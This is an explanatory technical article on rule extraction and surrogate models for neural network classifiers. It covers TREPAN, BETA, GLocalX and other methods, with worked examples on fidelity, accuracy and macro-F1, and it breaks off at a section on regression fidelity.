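# Global rules extracted from neural networks by surrogate models, and whether they reflect how the network works

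## What does it mean to extract rules from a neural network?

Rule extraction techniques describe a trained neural network in a form people can read, most often a decision tree or a set of if-then rules. Rule extraction is older than deep learning. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988 and review 89 papers. Many of these papers are from the 1990s, and research picked up again in recent years after a lull.

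Most rule extraction concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes a list of input features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol level, and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "heart disease" or "no heart disease". A neural network computes such a function by passing the features through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve or cutoff. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples with known answers. After training, the function stays fixed, and anyone who has the weights can compute its output for any input.

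A neural network's weights are hard to understand even when all of them are available. Craven and Shavlik (1997) pointed out in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* that a typical network of the 1990s had hundreds or thousands of weights, and large current models have billions. The effect of one feature may also depend on the others, so the same change can raise the output for one patient and lower it for another. The units in the middle layers, called hidden units, seldom stand for anything we have a name for. A meaningful property is usually spread across many units, and each unit helps represent several properties.

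Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictive behaviour. This definition does not require the description to go through the same steps as the network.

### A network small enough to read

Craven and Shavlik illustrate the task with a toy network that has five yes/no features, x₁ to x₅ (1 for true, 0 for false), and no hidden units. It computes one score:

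score = 6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ − 9

The output is "yes" when the score is above zero and "no" otherwise. Three rules cover every "yes":

- yes if x₁ and x₂ and x₃
- yes if x₁ and x₂ and not x₅
- yes if x₁ and x₃ and not x₅

The middle rule requires x₁ and x₂ to be true and x₅ to be false, which gives a score of 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. x₃ can only raise the score, by 4, and x₄ doesn't change it, so the output is "yes" whatever their values. Without the condition on x₅, the score could fall to −3 and the rule would be wrong for some inputs. The rule is therefore valid and as general as it can be.

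If a network's features and classes are all discrete, some finite set of rules describes it exactly, because it has only finitely many possible inputs (32 in the toy case). Finding that set is harder, because n yes/no features allow 3ⁿ candidate rules using "and" alone, since each feature can appear as true, appear as false or be left out. That makes 243 candidates for five features and about 7 × 10²³ for fifty. With continuous features such as age, a finite set of simple threshold rules that matches the network exactly may not even exist, so in practice most extracted rules are approximations.

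### The forms that rules take

The same function can appear in several notations. All four below give the toy network's output on all 32 inputs.

| Form | The toy network in that form |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | x₁ false: no. x₁ true and x₅ false: check x₂ (true: yes; false: check x₃, true: yes, false: no). x₁ true and x₅ true: check x₂ (false: no; true: check x₃, true: yes, false: no). |
| Ordered decision list | If not x₁, no; else if x₂ and x₃, yes; else if x₅, no; else if x₂, yes; else if x₃, yes; else no. |
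| Unordered rule set | The three "yes" rules above, and "no" when none of them applies. |
| m-of-n test | Yes if x₁ and at least 2 of {x₂, x₃, not x₅}. |

In a decision tree, every input follows one path from the root to a leaf. The checks along that path, joined by "and", make a rule. Collecting the paths that end in the same class gives one formula per class. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) uses this method to turn a shallow tree into a rule set.

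In an ordered list, the first rule whose condition holds determines the output, so a later rule applies only if no earlier condition holds. For example, "else if x₂, yes" in the table applies only when x₁ is true and both x₃ and x₅ are false. This dependence on earlier rules makes long lists hard to read.

Each rule in an unordered set applies independently of the others, so rules can conflict. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) define a rule as a conjunction of conditions paired with an outcome, and they add a default rule for inputs that match no other rule. Two rules with different outcomes may apply to the same input, and the set then needs a tie-breaking procedure to give a definite output. They found such conflicts in sets produced by well-known rule-learning toolkits in their experiments. They treat a decision tree as the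 special case in which exactly one rule applies to each input, so no conflict can arise.

An m-of-n test is true when at least m of its n conditions are true. It is equivalent to "and" when m equals n, and to "or" when m is 1. For values of m in between, it can make rules much shorter, since one 2-of-3 test replaces three conjunctions. Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, built an extraction method around these tests because a unit that adds up similar weights behaves much like one. They applied it to a network of about 3,000 connections that recognised promoters, the DNA sites where the copying of a gene begins, and got nine rules. They admitted that the rules were somewhat murky, though far easier to follow than the network.

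### Explaining a model or replacing it

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over all its inputs. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the refusal of one loan application, and rules that serve it need to match the model only around that case. That is the easier job, and the survey *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) accordingly rates local rules as the more faithful of the two. (Older papers use the words differently. For Craven and Shavlik in 1997, "global" rules link a network's inputs to its outputs and "local" rules describe single units.)

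A global explanation is usually given by a surrogate, a readable model trained to reproduce another model's outputs. An ordinary tree-learning program can make one. Vidal and Ferry (2026) observe in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that it is enough to replace the true labels in the training data with the network's outputs. The surrogate's job is to show what the network does, so if the network tends to miss heart disease in young women, a good surrogate should miss it too, even though a tree trained on the true diagnoses should catch those cases.

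In 2004, Zhi-Hua Zhou distinguished rule extraction *using* neural networks from rule extraction *for* neural networks. The first uses the network to obtain accurate rules, after which nobody needs the network. The second keeps the network in service and uses the rules to study it. Bewley (2020) revisits the distinction for newer systems in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* and sees no coherent halfway point between the two aims.

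### How far a method looks inside

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, sorted the early methods along five dimensions. The dimension that lasted is how much a method uses the network's internals.

Pedagogical methods give the network cases, record its outputs, and learn rules from these input-output pairs alone. They are now called model-agnostic because the same procedure works on any classifier. One example is TREPAN, a 1995 program that grows a decision tree by querying the network.

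Decompositional methods use the network's hidden activations or weights. They express each hidden and output unit as rules about the units that feed into it, then combine these rules. In another example from Craven and Shavlik, the output is "yes" if any of three hidden units is on. One unit is on when x₁ and x₂ are true, another when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true, and the last when x₅ is true. Substituting these conditions into the output rule gives "yes if (x₁ and x₂) or (x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or x₅". The procedure assumes that each hidden unit is effectively either on or off, but real units often take values in between.

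Mixed methods, called "eclectic" in the 1995 survey, use the network's architecture or weights to help a rule learner, but their rules link inputs directly to outputs.

*From MLPs to Logic* (Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, 2026) still uses this division, and describes decompositional methods as highly faithful but says they require a lot of computation. They are faithful only to the extent that the on-or-off approximation is accurate.

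### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Here f is the network, g is the surrogate, and x₁ … x_N are N test cases with true labels y₁ … y_N. Each x now stands for a whole case rather than a single feature. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

fidelity = (1/N) · Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate matches the network, and accuracy is the share on which it matches the truth. Suppose someone fits a simpler surrogate, "yes if x₁ and x₂, otherwise no", to the toy network and runs both on ten cases. The columns x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₅ are features, as before, and x₄ is left out because it has no effect.

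| Case | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₅ | True label | Network | Surrogate | Matches network? | Matches truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | yes | yes | ✓ | ✗ |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no | yes | no | ✗ | ✓ |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | yes | ✗ | ✓ |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | no | ✓ | ✓ |
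| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | no | no | ✓ | ✓ |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no | no | ✓ | ✓ |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no | no | no | ✓ | ✓ |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | no | ✓ | ✓ |

The surrogate's fidelity is 8/10 and its accuracy is 9/10, while the network's accuracy is 7/10. The surrogate is better than the network as a replacement, but it has a serious defect as an explanation because it doesn't show the network's mistakes on cases 4 and 5. The surrogate and the network are both wrong on case 2, and this shared mistake counts towards fidelity. If the surrogate's author changes its output on case 4 to "yes", fidelity rises to 9/10 and accuracy falls to 8/10. Bewley, following Zhou, treats this trade-off as unavoidable whenever the network is imperfect, and recommends choosing the score that fits the purpose.

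High accuracy does not show that extracted rules match the network. In early tests by Towell and Shavlik on two DNA problems, the extracted rules classified unseen sequences better than the networks they came from. Such rules are useful to a biologist, but because their error rates differed from the networks' on the same sequences, they must have disagreed with the networks on some of them. Alsowail and colleagues extracted 14 rules from a breast-cancer classifier and found that deleting three of them raised accuracy from 0.89 to 0.92. They measured accuracy against the true diagnoses, so the gain does not establish that the remaining 11 rules copy the network any better.

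Size stands in for readability, which is hard to measure directly. For a set of r rules in which rule i has kᵢ conditions:

total conditions = k₁ + k₂ + … + k_r

average rule length = (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_r) / r

The toy network's unordered set has three "yes" rules with nine conditions in total, an average of three per rule. For trees, Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, count the internal nodes, where the tree branches, and the symbols in the tests. An m-of-n test counts as n symbols. The toy tree has six internal nodes, and the m-of-n version needs four symbols. The rule set, the tree and the m-of-n version all describe the same function, so a size score partly measures the notation.

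### The input gradient

Some methods also use the input gradient, which is the rate at which a network's output changes as each input feature changes slightly. For example, a network might take a single feature x, a blood-test reading, and output the probability of disease, p = 1/(1 + e^−(x−3)). Increasing x from 3 to 3.1 raises the probability from 0.500 to 0.525, a rate of 0.025/0.1 = 0.25. At x = 6, the same step raises it only from 0.953 to 0.957, a rate of about 0.04. The gradient therefore depends on the input and can differ greatly from one patient to another. With many features, it is a list of rates, one per feature.

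A tiny change in an input almost never flips a yes-or-no label, so the label's gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Researchers instead take the gradient of the score or probability behind the label.

### Three kinds of agreement

In current practice, a reader may interpret a surrogate in place of the original model if the two are similar enough. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) sets out this principle. Similarity can mean three different things.

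Agreement on sampled inputs means that the surrogate and the network give the same output on a finite set of cases, which is all that fidelity measures. The surrogate in the table above would have scored 100% if cases 4 and 5 had been left out. Most surrogates in use are of this kind, which Vidal and Ferry call empirical.

g and f agree as functions on all inputs if g(x) = f(x) for every x in the domain, including inputs no one has tried. The four notations for the toy network agree with it in this sense. This standard is demanding for larger models. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to compile a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, into the smallest single tree that gives identical outputs everywhere. They also proved that even checking whether a given tree always gives the same outputs as a given forest is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in every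 case. A compromise is to require identical outputs only on plausible inputs.

Agreement in mechanism means that the surrogate's steps correspond to the internal steps by which the network turns an input into an output. The toy network adds up all its weighted inputs at once, while the tree checks features one after another, so identical outputs don't show that their mechanisms agree. Testing for this agreement requires evidence from inside the network. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines large pretrained models for spreadsheet-like data, includes one such test. The experimenters intervene in the model to preserve only the components named in a proposed rule, then check whether the rule still matches the model's outputs. A rule fails if it matched the intact model only because of components it leaves out.

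## How are rules fitted to a network's outputs?

The basic way to build a surrogate is to choose a set of inputs, record the network's output for each, and fit a readable model to the resulting pairs. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about explanations, does this in five lines of Python, including training the network, and uses a decision tree of depth three as the surrogate.

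The weakness of this method is that it can run short of cases. A tree-learning program starts with every case at the root, finds the check that best separates the classes, and sends each case down the matching branch, where further checks divide the cases again. If 300 patients split evenly each time, a node four levels down has about 19 of them, and a check chosen from so few may reflect chance. A doctor would have to find and diagnose more patients to get more labelled cases, but a network can label any input with almost no effort, including made-up patients. Extraction methods differ most in whether they have the network label extra inputs and in which inputs they choose.

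### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik built TREPAN around these extra inputs. They call the network an oracle because it gives the right answer to every query, where "right" means only whatever the network outputs. The program works as follows:

1. It labels the training cases with the network's outputs.
2. It starts with a tree that is a single leaf. At each later round it picks the leaf where a split could raise fidelity the most.
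3. It draws new inputs that would reach this leaf and labels them with the network, until the leaf has enough cases (at least 1,000 in the experiments).
4. It chooses a check using all of these cases and splits the leaf.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the tree reaches a size limit or no leaf needs splitting.

The program ranks the leaves in step 2 with a simple product:

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

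Here reach(n) is the share of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the tree's fidelity on those inputs. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them has priority 0.04. A leaf that receives 10% of inputs and matches the network on half of them has priority 0.05, so it comes first. This ordering, called best-first growth, lets the user stop at any size. In his thesis, Craven compared it with adding a whole level at a time. The fidelity curves were close in all six tasks, so the main benefit was finer control over tree size.

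The new inputs in step 3 must satisfy every check on the path from the root to the leaf. For a leaf below "age over 60" and "high cholesterol", the program generates only patients who meet both conditions. It draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data, restricted to the allowed range. It estimates the distribution with frequency counts for discrete features, and with a smooth curve for continuous ones, made by adding together small bell curves centered on each training value.

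An m-of-n check on the path takes more work because an input can satisfy it in several ways. In Craven's example, an input must have x₁ > 0.4 and satisfy at least one of two conditions, "x₁ < 0.6" and "x₂ is true". Suppose x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, and x₂ is true half the time. Given that x₁ > 0.4, the first condition holds with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 1/2. The program picks one condition to enforce, with probabilities in the same ratio (2/5 and 3/5), and then draws the remaining values.

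TREPAN finds its m-of-n checks by greedy search. It starts with the best check on a single feature, then tries adding conditions. Each addition either keeps m the same, as in going from 2-of-{a, b} to 2-of-{a, b, c}, or raises it by one, as in going from 2-of-{a, b, c} to 3-of-{a, b, c, d}. TREPAN stops splitting a leaf when the queries show, with high confidence, that nearly all inputs reaching it (95% in the experiments) get the same class. The experiments also limited each tree to 15 internal nodes.

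Craven and Shavlik tested the program on four tasks and compared it with baselines including C4.5, a standard tree learner trained on the true labels. They measured accuracy and fidelity on real cases held out from training.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 nodes | TREPAN nodes (symbols) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 (20.8) |
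| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 (23.8) |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 (36.0) |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 (20.8) |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter task. They also had fewer nodes, though each node could hold a longer test. Their fidelity to the networks was respectable but imperfect. The heart-disease tree disagreed with the network on about one patient in 17, and the promoter tree matched the true labels slightly more often than it matched the network.

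Craven also extracted a tree with four internal nodes from an elevator-control network that estimated the value of stopping and of continuing. The tree chose the same action as the network in 89% to 92% of cases, depending on the traffic. Most disagreements occurred when the network's two estimates were nearly equal. These matter less than disagreements over clear decisions, but a single fidelity figure doesn't distinguish between them.

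### Sampling from a fitted distribution

TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can invent patients whose age, diagnoses and prescriptions never occur together. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also drew new inputs at every node, but they first fitted one joint distribution P to the training inputs. P is a mixture of K bell-shaped clusters:

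p(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ · Πᵢ N(xᵢ; μⱼᵢ, σⱼᵢ²)

The weight φⱼ is the share of inputs in cluster j, and μⱼᵢ and σⱼᵢ are the centre and width of that cluster for feature i. Features are independent within each cluster but can still be correlated across P as a whole. For example, if one cluster holds young patients with low blood pressure and another holds older patients with high blood pressure, P will rarely produce a young patient with high blood pressure.

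The checks on a path confine each feature to an interval, so the inputs that reach a leaf form a box. The program picks a cluster with probability proportional to how much of it lies inside the box, then draws each feature from the part of that cluster's bell curve that lies within the feature's interval, so every sampled input reaches the leaf. An older method, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the leaf, so few remain for deeper leaves.

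The program then looks for the split with the largest gain. If C stands for the conditions on the path to the leaf, the impurity of the leaf is

H(C) = (1 − Σ_y Pr[f(x) = y | C]²) · Pr[C]

and the gain from splitting feature i at threshold t is

gain = H(C) − H(C and xᵢ ≤ t) − H(C and xᵢ > t)

Impurity is zero when the network gives every input in the leaf the same class. If a leaf holds 20% of inputs and the network classifies half of them as "yes" and half as "no", its impurity is (1 − 0.25 − 0.25) × 0.2 = 0.1. A split that completely separated the two classes would reduce the impurity to zero, a gain of 0.1.

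Bastani and colleagues proved a guarantee about this procedure. Let T* be the tree that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited samples, and let T̂ be the tree it builds with n samples at each node. For any ε and δ above zero, some n is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Pr[T̂(x) ≠ T*(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from P

The proof assumes that P has a bounded density and range and that no two best splits tie exactly.

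The theorem covers only the error from finite sampling. The network f does not appear in the inequality, so T* itself may match the network badly. If the size limit allows one split and matching the network takes three, more samples will only bring the program closer to the same inadequate tree. Greedy search can also miss a good tree of the right size. Suppose the network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two features is high. Neither feature separates the classes on its own, so the first split looks almost worthless even though a second split would complete the rule. The guarantee is also relative to P, which may represent real inputs poorly.

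The experiments show the stability expected from the theorem. On a diabetes task, the researchers extracted ten trees from the same model and compared them in pairs. With 2,000 samples, 52% of corresponding nodes were identical, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%.

The method also had higher fidelity than CART, a standard tree learner, in all twelve combinations of task and model, though often only slightly. For neural networks, its F₁ score for agreement with the network (1 is perfect) was 0.956 against CART's 0.949 on breast cancer, 0.997 against 0.964 on skin disease, and 0.842 against 0.820 on prostate cancer.

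For the diabetes model, a random forest, the extracted tree gave a lower risk to patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they also had diagnoses such as a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no medical link, but suggested that these patients had seen a doctor in the past year and might have received advice that lowered their risk. Bastani and colleagues then found the same pattern in the data and in the forest itself, and the direct check on the forest confirmed the hypothesis about the model that they had drawn from the tree.

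### Choosing a whole rule set at once

A greedy tree learner chooses its splits one at a time and does not revise them. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues (2017) instead scored complete rule sets and searched for the best one. Their method, BETA, produces rules on two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as patients over 50, and inner rules describe the network's behaviour within that group, such as "if smoker and no exercise, then depressed". BETA takes its candidate conditions from combinations that occur often in the data.

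Five quantities enter the score:

- Disagreement counts, for each rule, the recorded cases that satisfy the rule but get a different class from the network.
- Rule overlap counts the cases that satisfy two rules at once, added up over all pairs of rules.
- Cover counts the cases that satisfy at least one rule.
- The number of conditions measures length.
- Feature overlap counts the features that appear in both an outer condition and its inner rules.

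Disagreement measures fidelity, while rule overlap and cover measure ambiguity. The other two measure how easy the rules are to read. The program maximises a weighted sum:

λ₁(P_max − conditions) + λ₂(O_max − feature overlap) + λ₃(O′_max − rule overlap) + λ₄ · cover + λ₅(F_max − disagreement)

Each "max" is a constant large enough to keep its term from going negative. The user also limits the number of rules, the length of the longest condition and the number of outer groups.

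Finding the best rule set under this score is NP-hard, so BETA uses a local search that adds, removes and swaps rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that the result reaches about a fifth of the best possible score. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the score includes very large constants. With equal weights, an empty rule set would earn more than half of the best score, because it has no disagreement, no overlap and no conditions. The measured results are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Vidal and Ferry suggest that solvers that find provably optimal small trees and rule lists could also do this job.

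The researchers tested BETA on a five-layer network that classified people as depressed or healthy, using records of about 33,000 people. With an average of ten conditions per rule, BETA's rules agreed with the network on about 85% of cases. The other methods needed at least 20 conditions per rule to reach the same agreement. BETA's rules covered 95% to 98% of cases and overlapped on only 1% to 2%.

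In a user study of BETA, 33 people each answered five questions about how the model would classify certain patients. Those given BETA's rules answered 94.5% correctly in 160 seconds on average, against 89.2% in 231 seconds for ordinary decision sets and 83.7% in 369 seconds for decision lists. A further 11 people, given BETA rules whose outer conditions used the features in the question, reached 98.3% in 78 seconds. The sample question includes the words "based on the approximation", so these scores measure how well people read the rules. With 85% agreement between the rules and the network, someone can read a rule correctly and still be wrong about the network. For their diabetes study, Bastani and colleagues directly compared the answers implied by each explanation with the behaviour of the forest it explained. The tree's answers matched on all four questions, and a rule list's on three.

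BETA computes every term of its score on recorded cases and never queries the network about new ones, so the score doesn't measure how the network treats combinations of features missing from the records.

### Building global rules from local ones

In *GLocalX*, Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021) assume that a network too complicated for one small tree to describe can still behave simply near any single input. They collect one local rule for each of many recorded cases and merge these rules into a short global set.

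The local rules come from a method called LORE. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi et al., 2018) explains that such local methods generate inputs close to the case being explained and label them with the model. LORE then fits a small decision tree to these labelled inputs and reads off the rule that covers the case.

GLocalX then merges rule sets in pairs, beginning with sets of one rule each. It measures the similarity of two sets by the cases they cover:

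similarity = (cases both sets cover) / (cases at least one set covers)

The program takes the most similar pair and works through a batch of 128 cases. If rules with the same outcome cover a case, it joins them into a more general rule. For example, "deny if age is at least 50 and job is office clerk" and "deny if age is at least 40" become "deny if age is at least 40". The job condition is dropped because only one rule has it.

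If the two rules' outcomes differ, the program narrows the less faithful rule to reduce the conflict. In the paper's example, the more faithful rule denies loans to unemployed people aged at least 25 who ask for at least 10,000. The less faithful rule approves loans to managers aged at least 20 who ask for more than 8,000. After the cut, it applies only to managers aged 20 to 25 who ask for between 8,000 and 10,000. The two rules could never apply to the same person, since one requires a manager and the other someone unemployed, yet the narrowed rule no longer covers a 40-year-old manager who asks for 12,000.

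The program accepts a merge only if it does not worsen the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules. When no merge passes this test, the program stops and keeps the most faithful rules. The table gives results for neural networks on two standard datasets, one on income and one on the risk of reoffending.

| Method | Income: fidelity | Income: rules | Reoffending: fidelity | Reoffending: rules |
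|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLocalX | 0.912 | 5 | 0.759 | 3 |
| GLocalX, merging on synthetic cases | 0.880 | 10 | 0.756 | 6 |
| CPAR (a rule learner) | 0.929 | 100 | 0.821 | 69 |
| Full decision tree | 0.917 | 1,068 | 0.789 | 1,014 |
| Pruned decision tree | 0.908 | 28 | 0.780 | 30 |
| All local rules, unmerged | 0.880 | 6,838 | 0.627 | 1,515 |

On the income data, five rules did nearly as well as a tree with more than a thousand rules. On the reoffending data, three rules scored six points lower than CPAR. Pooling the local rules without merging them gave poor results on both datasets, which shows that a rule can be accurate near the case it was derived from but misleading elsewhere. The two identical scores of 0.880 may be the share of people to whom the network gives the more common label, since rules that always gave that label would score exactly that share.

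Short rule sets can still contain redundant rules. For a random forest trained on the reoffending data, Setzu and colleagues list a set of six rules with a fidelity of 0.86. Three are stricter versions of another rule with the same outcome, which makes them logically redundant. They can still affect the output, because when rules conflict, GLocalX follows the most accurate one that applies.

Later methods also start from individual cases but combine the rules differently. *CFIRE* (2025) takes the features that a local explainer marks as important for each case, finds sets of them that recur together, and builds rules that use only those features. The researchers tested it on 50 accurate models per task, because equally accurate models can behave differently and a method might suit some of them by luck.

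*Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) selects local rules instead of merging them. For each training case, the Fidex program starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the threshold that most raises the rule's fidelity. It stops when the network gives the same class to every training case the rule covers, or when it reaches a step limit. FidexGlo then ranks all these rules by how many cases they cover and takes them from the top until they cover every training case.

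Bologna and colleagues take the rules' thresholds from the network itself. The first layer of their networks turns each feature into a fixed number of steps, so the output can change only at known values, which they compute from the first-layer weights. For this reason, they do not call the method model-agnostic. To explain an image classifier, they insert such a layer after the input and train the rest of the network with it in place.

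On a breast-cancer dataset, FidexGlo's rules agreed with ensembles of small networks on 99.4% of held-out cases, a measure called fidelity, using about 14 rules. Image datasets required many more rules. For handwritten digits, fidelity was 96.4% with about 6,080 rules, about one for every ten training images. For smiling faces it was 93.1% with about 6,770 rules, and for cracks in buildings it was 99.3% with about 1,100. Each condition in these rules tests the brightness of one pixel. An image run took about 13 hours on 128 processors. The researchers acknowledge that reading thousands of rules takes a long time.

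When an input satisfies rules for different classes, FidexGlo keeps the rules for the class that the network outputs and discards the rest. If the fidelity scores include such inputs, they are higher than they would be if the rules were applied without the network's output. Some new inputs satisfy no rule, and for these the researchers suggest running the local method again.

### Evolving a rule set

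*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) searches for rules with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps a population of 100 rule sets, recombines and mutates them for 200 generations, and favours the sets that agree most often with the network's outputs. In some runs it also favours sets with fewer conditions.

This second goal made the rules much shorter. The average number of conditions in the whole set fell from 38.6 to 1.5 on one version of a breast-cancer dataset, and from 196.8 to 10.1 on one version of a diabetes dataset. Accuracy mostly stayed about the same and sometimes improved. However, a condition may compare two features or raise one to a power, so it can be harder to read than a condition in an ordinary tree.

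Kodavanti and colleagues also asked whether rules could be extracted from a network without its training data. They replaced the original inputs with random values between each feature's minimum and maximum, and used the network to label them. The network in the table was trained on the middle 80% of the data. "Middle" refers to held-out cases from that part, and "tail" to cases with extreme values. All figures are accuracy on the true labels, and the rules were evolved without brevity as a goal.

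| Dataset | Test cases | Network | Rules from original inputs | Rules from random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | middle | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.927 |
| Breast cancer | tail | 0.759 | 0.909 | 0.867 |
| Heart disease | middle | 0.888 | 0.900 | 0.835 |
| Heart disease | tail | 0.777 | 0.829 | 0.800 |
| Diabetes | middle | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes | tail | 0.692 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

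Kodavanti and colleagues take the tail results as a sign that the rules capture general principles and so extrapolate better than the network. But the rules classify 90.9% of the breast-cancer tail cases correctly and the network classifies 75.9% correctly, so the two disagree on at least 15% of them. The rules describe the network least accurately for unusual patients, for whom the network also makes the most mistakes.

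The network got every case in the first row right, so a rule set's accuracy there equals its fidelity. Random inputs lowered that fidelity from 94.7% to 92.7%. The researchers attribute the drop to random inputs often falling where the network had little training data and behaves erratically, so that the rules use up their few conditions copying that behaviour.

### Where the query inputs come from

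NeuroRule's random inputs are one extreme among the choices that these methods make.

| Method | Inputs used to fit the rules | Inputs used to score them |
|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Training cases, plus inputs drawn feature by feature at each node | Held-out real cases |
| Tree extraction with active sampling | Inputs drawn at each node from a fitted mixture | Held-out real cases |
| BETA | Recorded cases | Recorded cases |
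| GLocalX | Invented neighbours of real cases for the local rules; real or synthetic cases for merging | Held-out real cases |
| FidexGlo | Training cases | Held-out real cases |
| NeuroRule | Training cases, or random values within each feature's range | Held-out real cases, with true labels |

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a study of local surrogates, distinguishes the inputs used to fit a surrogate (the fitting distribution) from those used to test it (the evaluation distribution). The distinction matters just as much for global rules, because the same tree can match the same network closely on some inputs and poorly on others. Suppose a tree matches a network on 98% of realistic inputs, such as patient records, and on 60% of unrealistic ones. If nine out of ten random inputs are unrealistic, the tree's fidelity on random inputs is 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.60, or about 64%.

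Craven's thesis has the most direct evidence on how the choice of inputs affects fidelity. TREPAN normally adds inputs drawn feature by feature to the training cases. Craven compared this with other sources of inputs on six tasks, always measuring fidelity on real held-out cases. Drawing inputs uniformly from the whole input space made fidelity considerably worse on three tasks, because TREPAN refined the tree in regions where real cases rarely occur. Using only the training cases made fidelity worse on three tasks, left it about the same on two, and improved it on one. On that last task, a telephone dataset, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95%. Its features depend heavily on one another, and the feature-by-feature draws broke those dependencies.

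More inputs help only if they resemble the inputs later used to judge the rules. TREPAN partly addresses this: it can re-estimate the distributions at a node from the training cases that reach it, if a statistical test finds that these distributions differ from those higher up in the tree. In Craven's tests, re-estimating made almost no difference on any of the six tasks, including the telephone data.

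Whether the inputs should be realistic depends on what the rules are for. Craven considers uniform sampling reasonable when the rules should be equally faithful across the whole input space. A hospital that wants to understand how a network treats its usual patients should draw inputs that resemble them. An auditor looking for strange behaviour on rare combinations of features needs to both fit and score the rules on inputs that contain those combinations. The auditor can't rely on the scores in the table above, because even the rules fitted to invented inputs were scored on recorded cases.

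## What does a fidelity score measure?

A fidelity score depends on which inputs the tester chose and how they measured agreement. The usual measure is the share of inputs for which the rules and the network give the same output, and it can be high even for rules that contain almost no information about the network.

### A constant answer can score 90%

Suppose a network screens 100 patients for a rare disease and outputs "no" for 90 and "yes" for the other 10. The rule "always no" matches the network on 90 patients, so its fidelity is 90%, even though it uses no features and misses every patient the network flags.

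Macro-averaged F1 exposes such a rule because it scores each class separately and then averages the scores. For a class k, TP is the number of cases that the surrogate and the network both put in the class, FP is the number that only the surrogate puts there, and FN is the number that only the network puts there. With K classes,

F1(k) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = (F1(1) + … + F1(K)) / K

The table compares "always no" with a set of rules that finds six of the ten "yes" patients and wrongly adds six others.

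| | "Always no" | Rules that use features |
|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 0 | 6 |
| Only the surrogate "yes" | 0 | 6 |
| Only the network "yes" | 10 | 4 |
| Both "no" | 90 | 84 |
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% |
| F1 for "yes" | 0 | 0.55 |
| F1 for "no" | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

Macro-F1 gives the ten "yes" patients as much weight as the 90 "no" patients. *Interpreting Random Forests* uses it for this reason when scoring models against the true labels. But it measures agreement with the forest by the plain share of mismatches, which would give the two surrogates above the same score. Another remedy is to report agreement separately for each class, as Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) do in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. "Always no" would then score 100% on the network's "no" cases and 0% on its "yes" cases. Both remedies get noisy when a class is very rare, because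 its score then depends on only a few patients.

When a network outputs a number, such as a predicted cost, researchers usually measure fidelity with R²:

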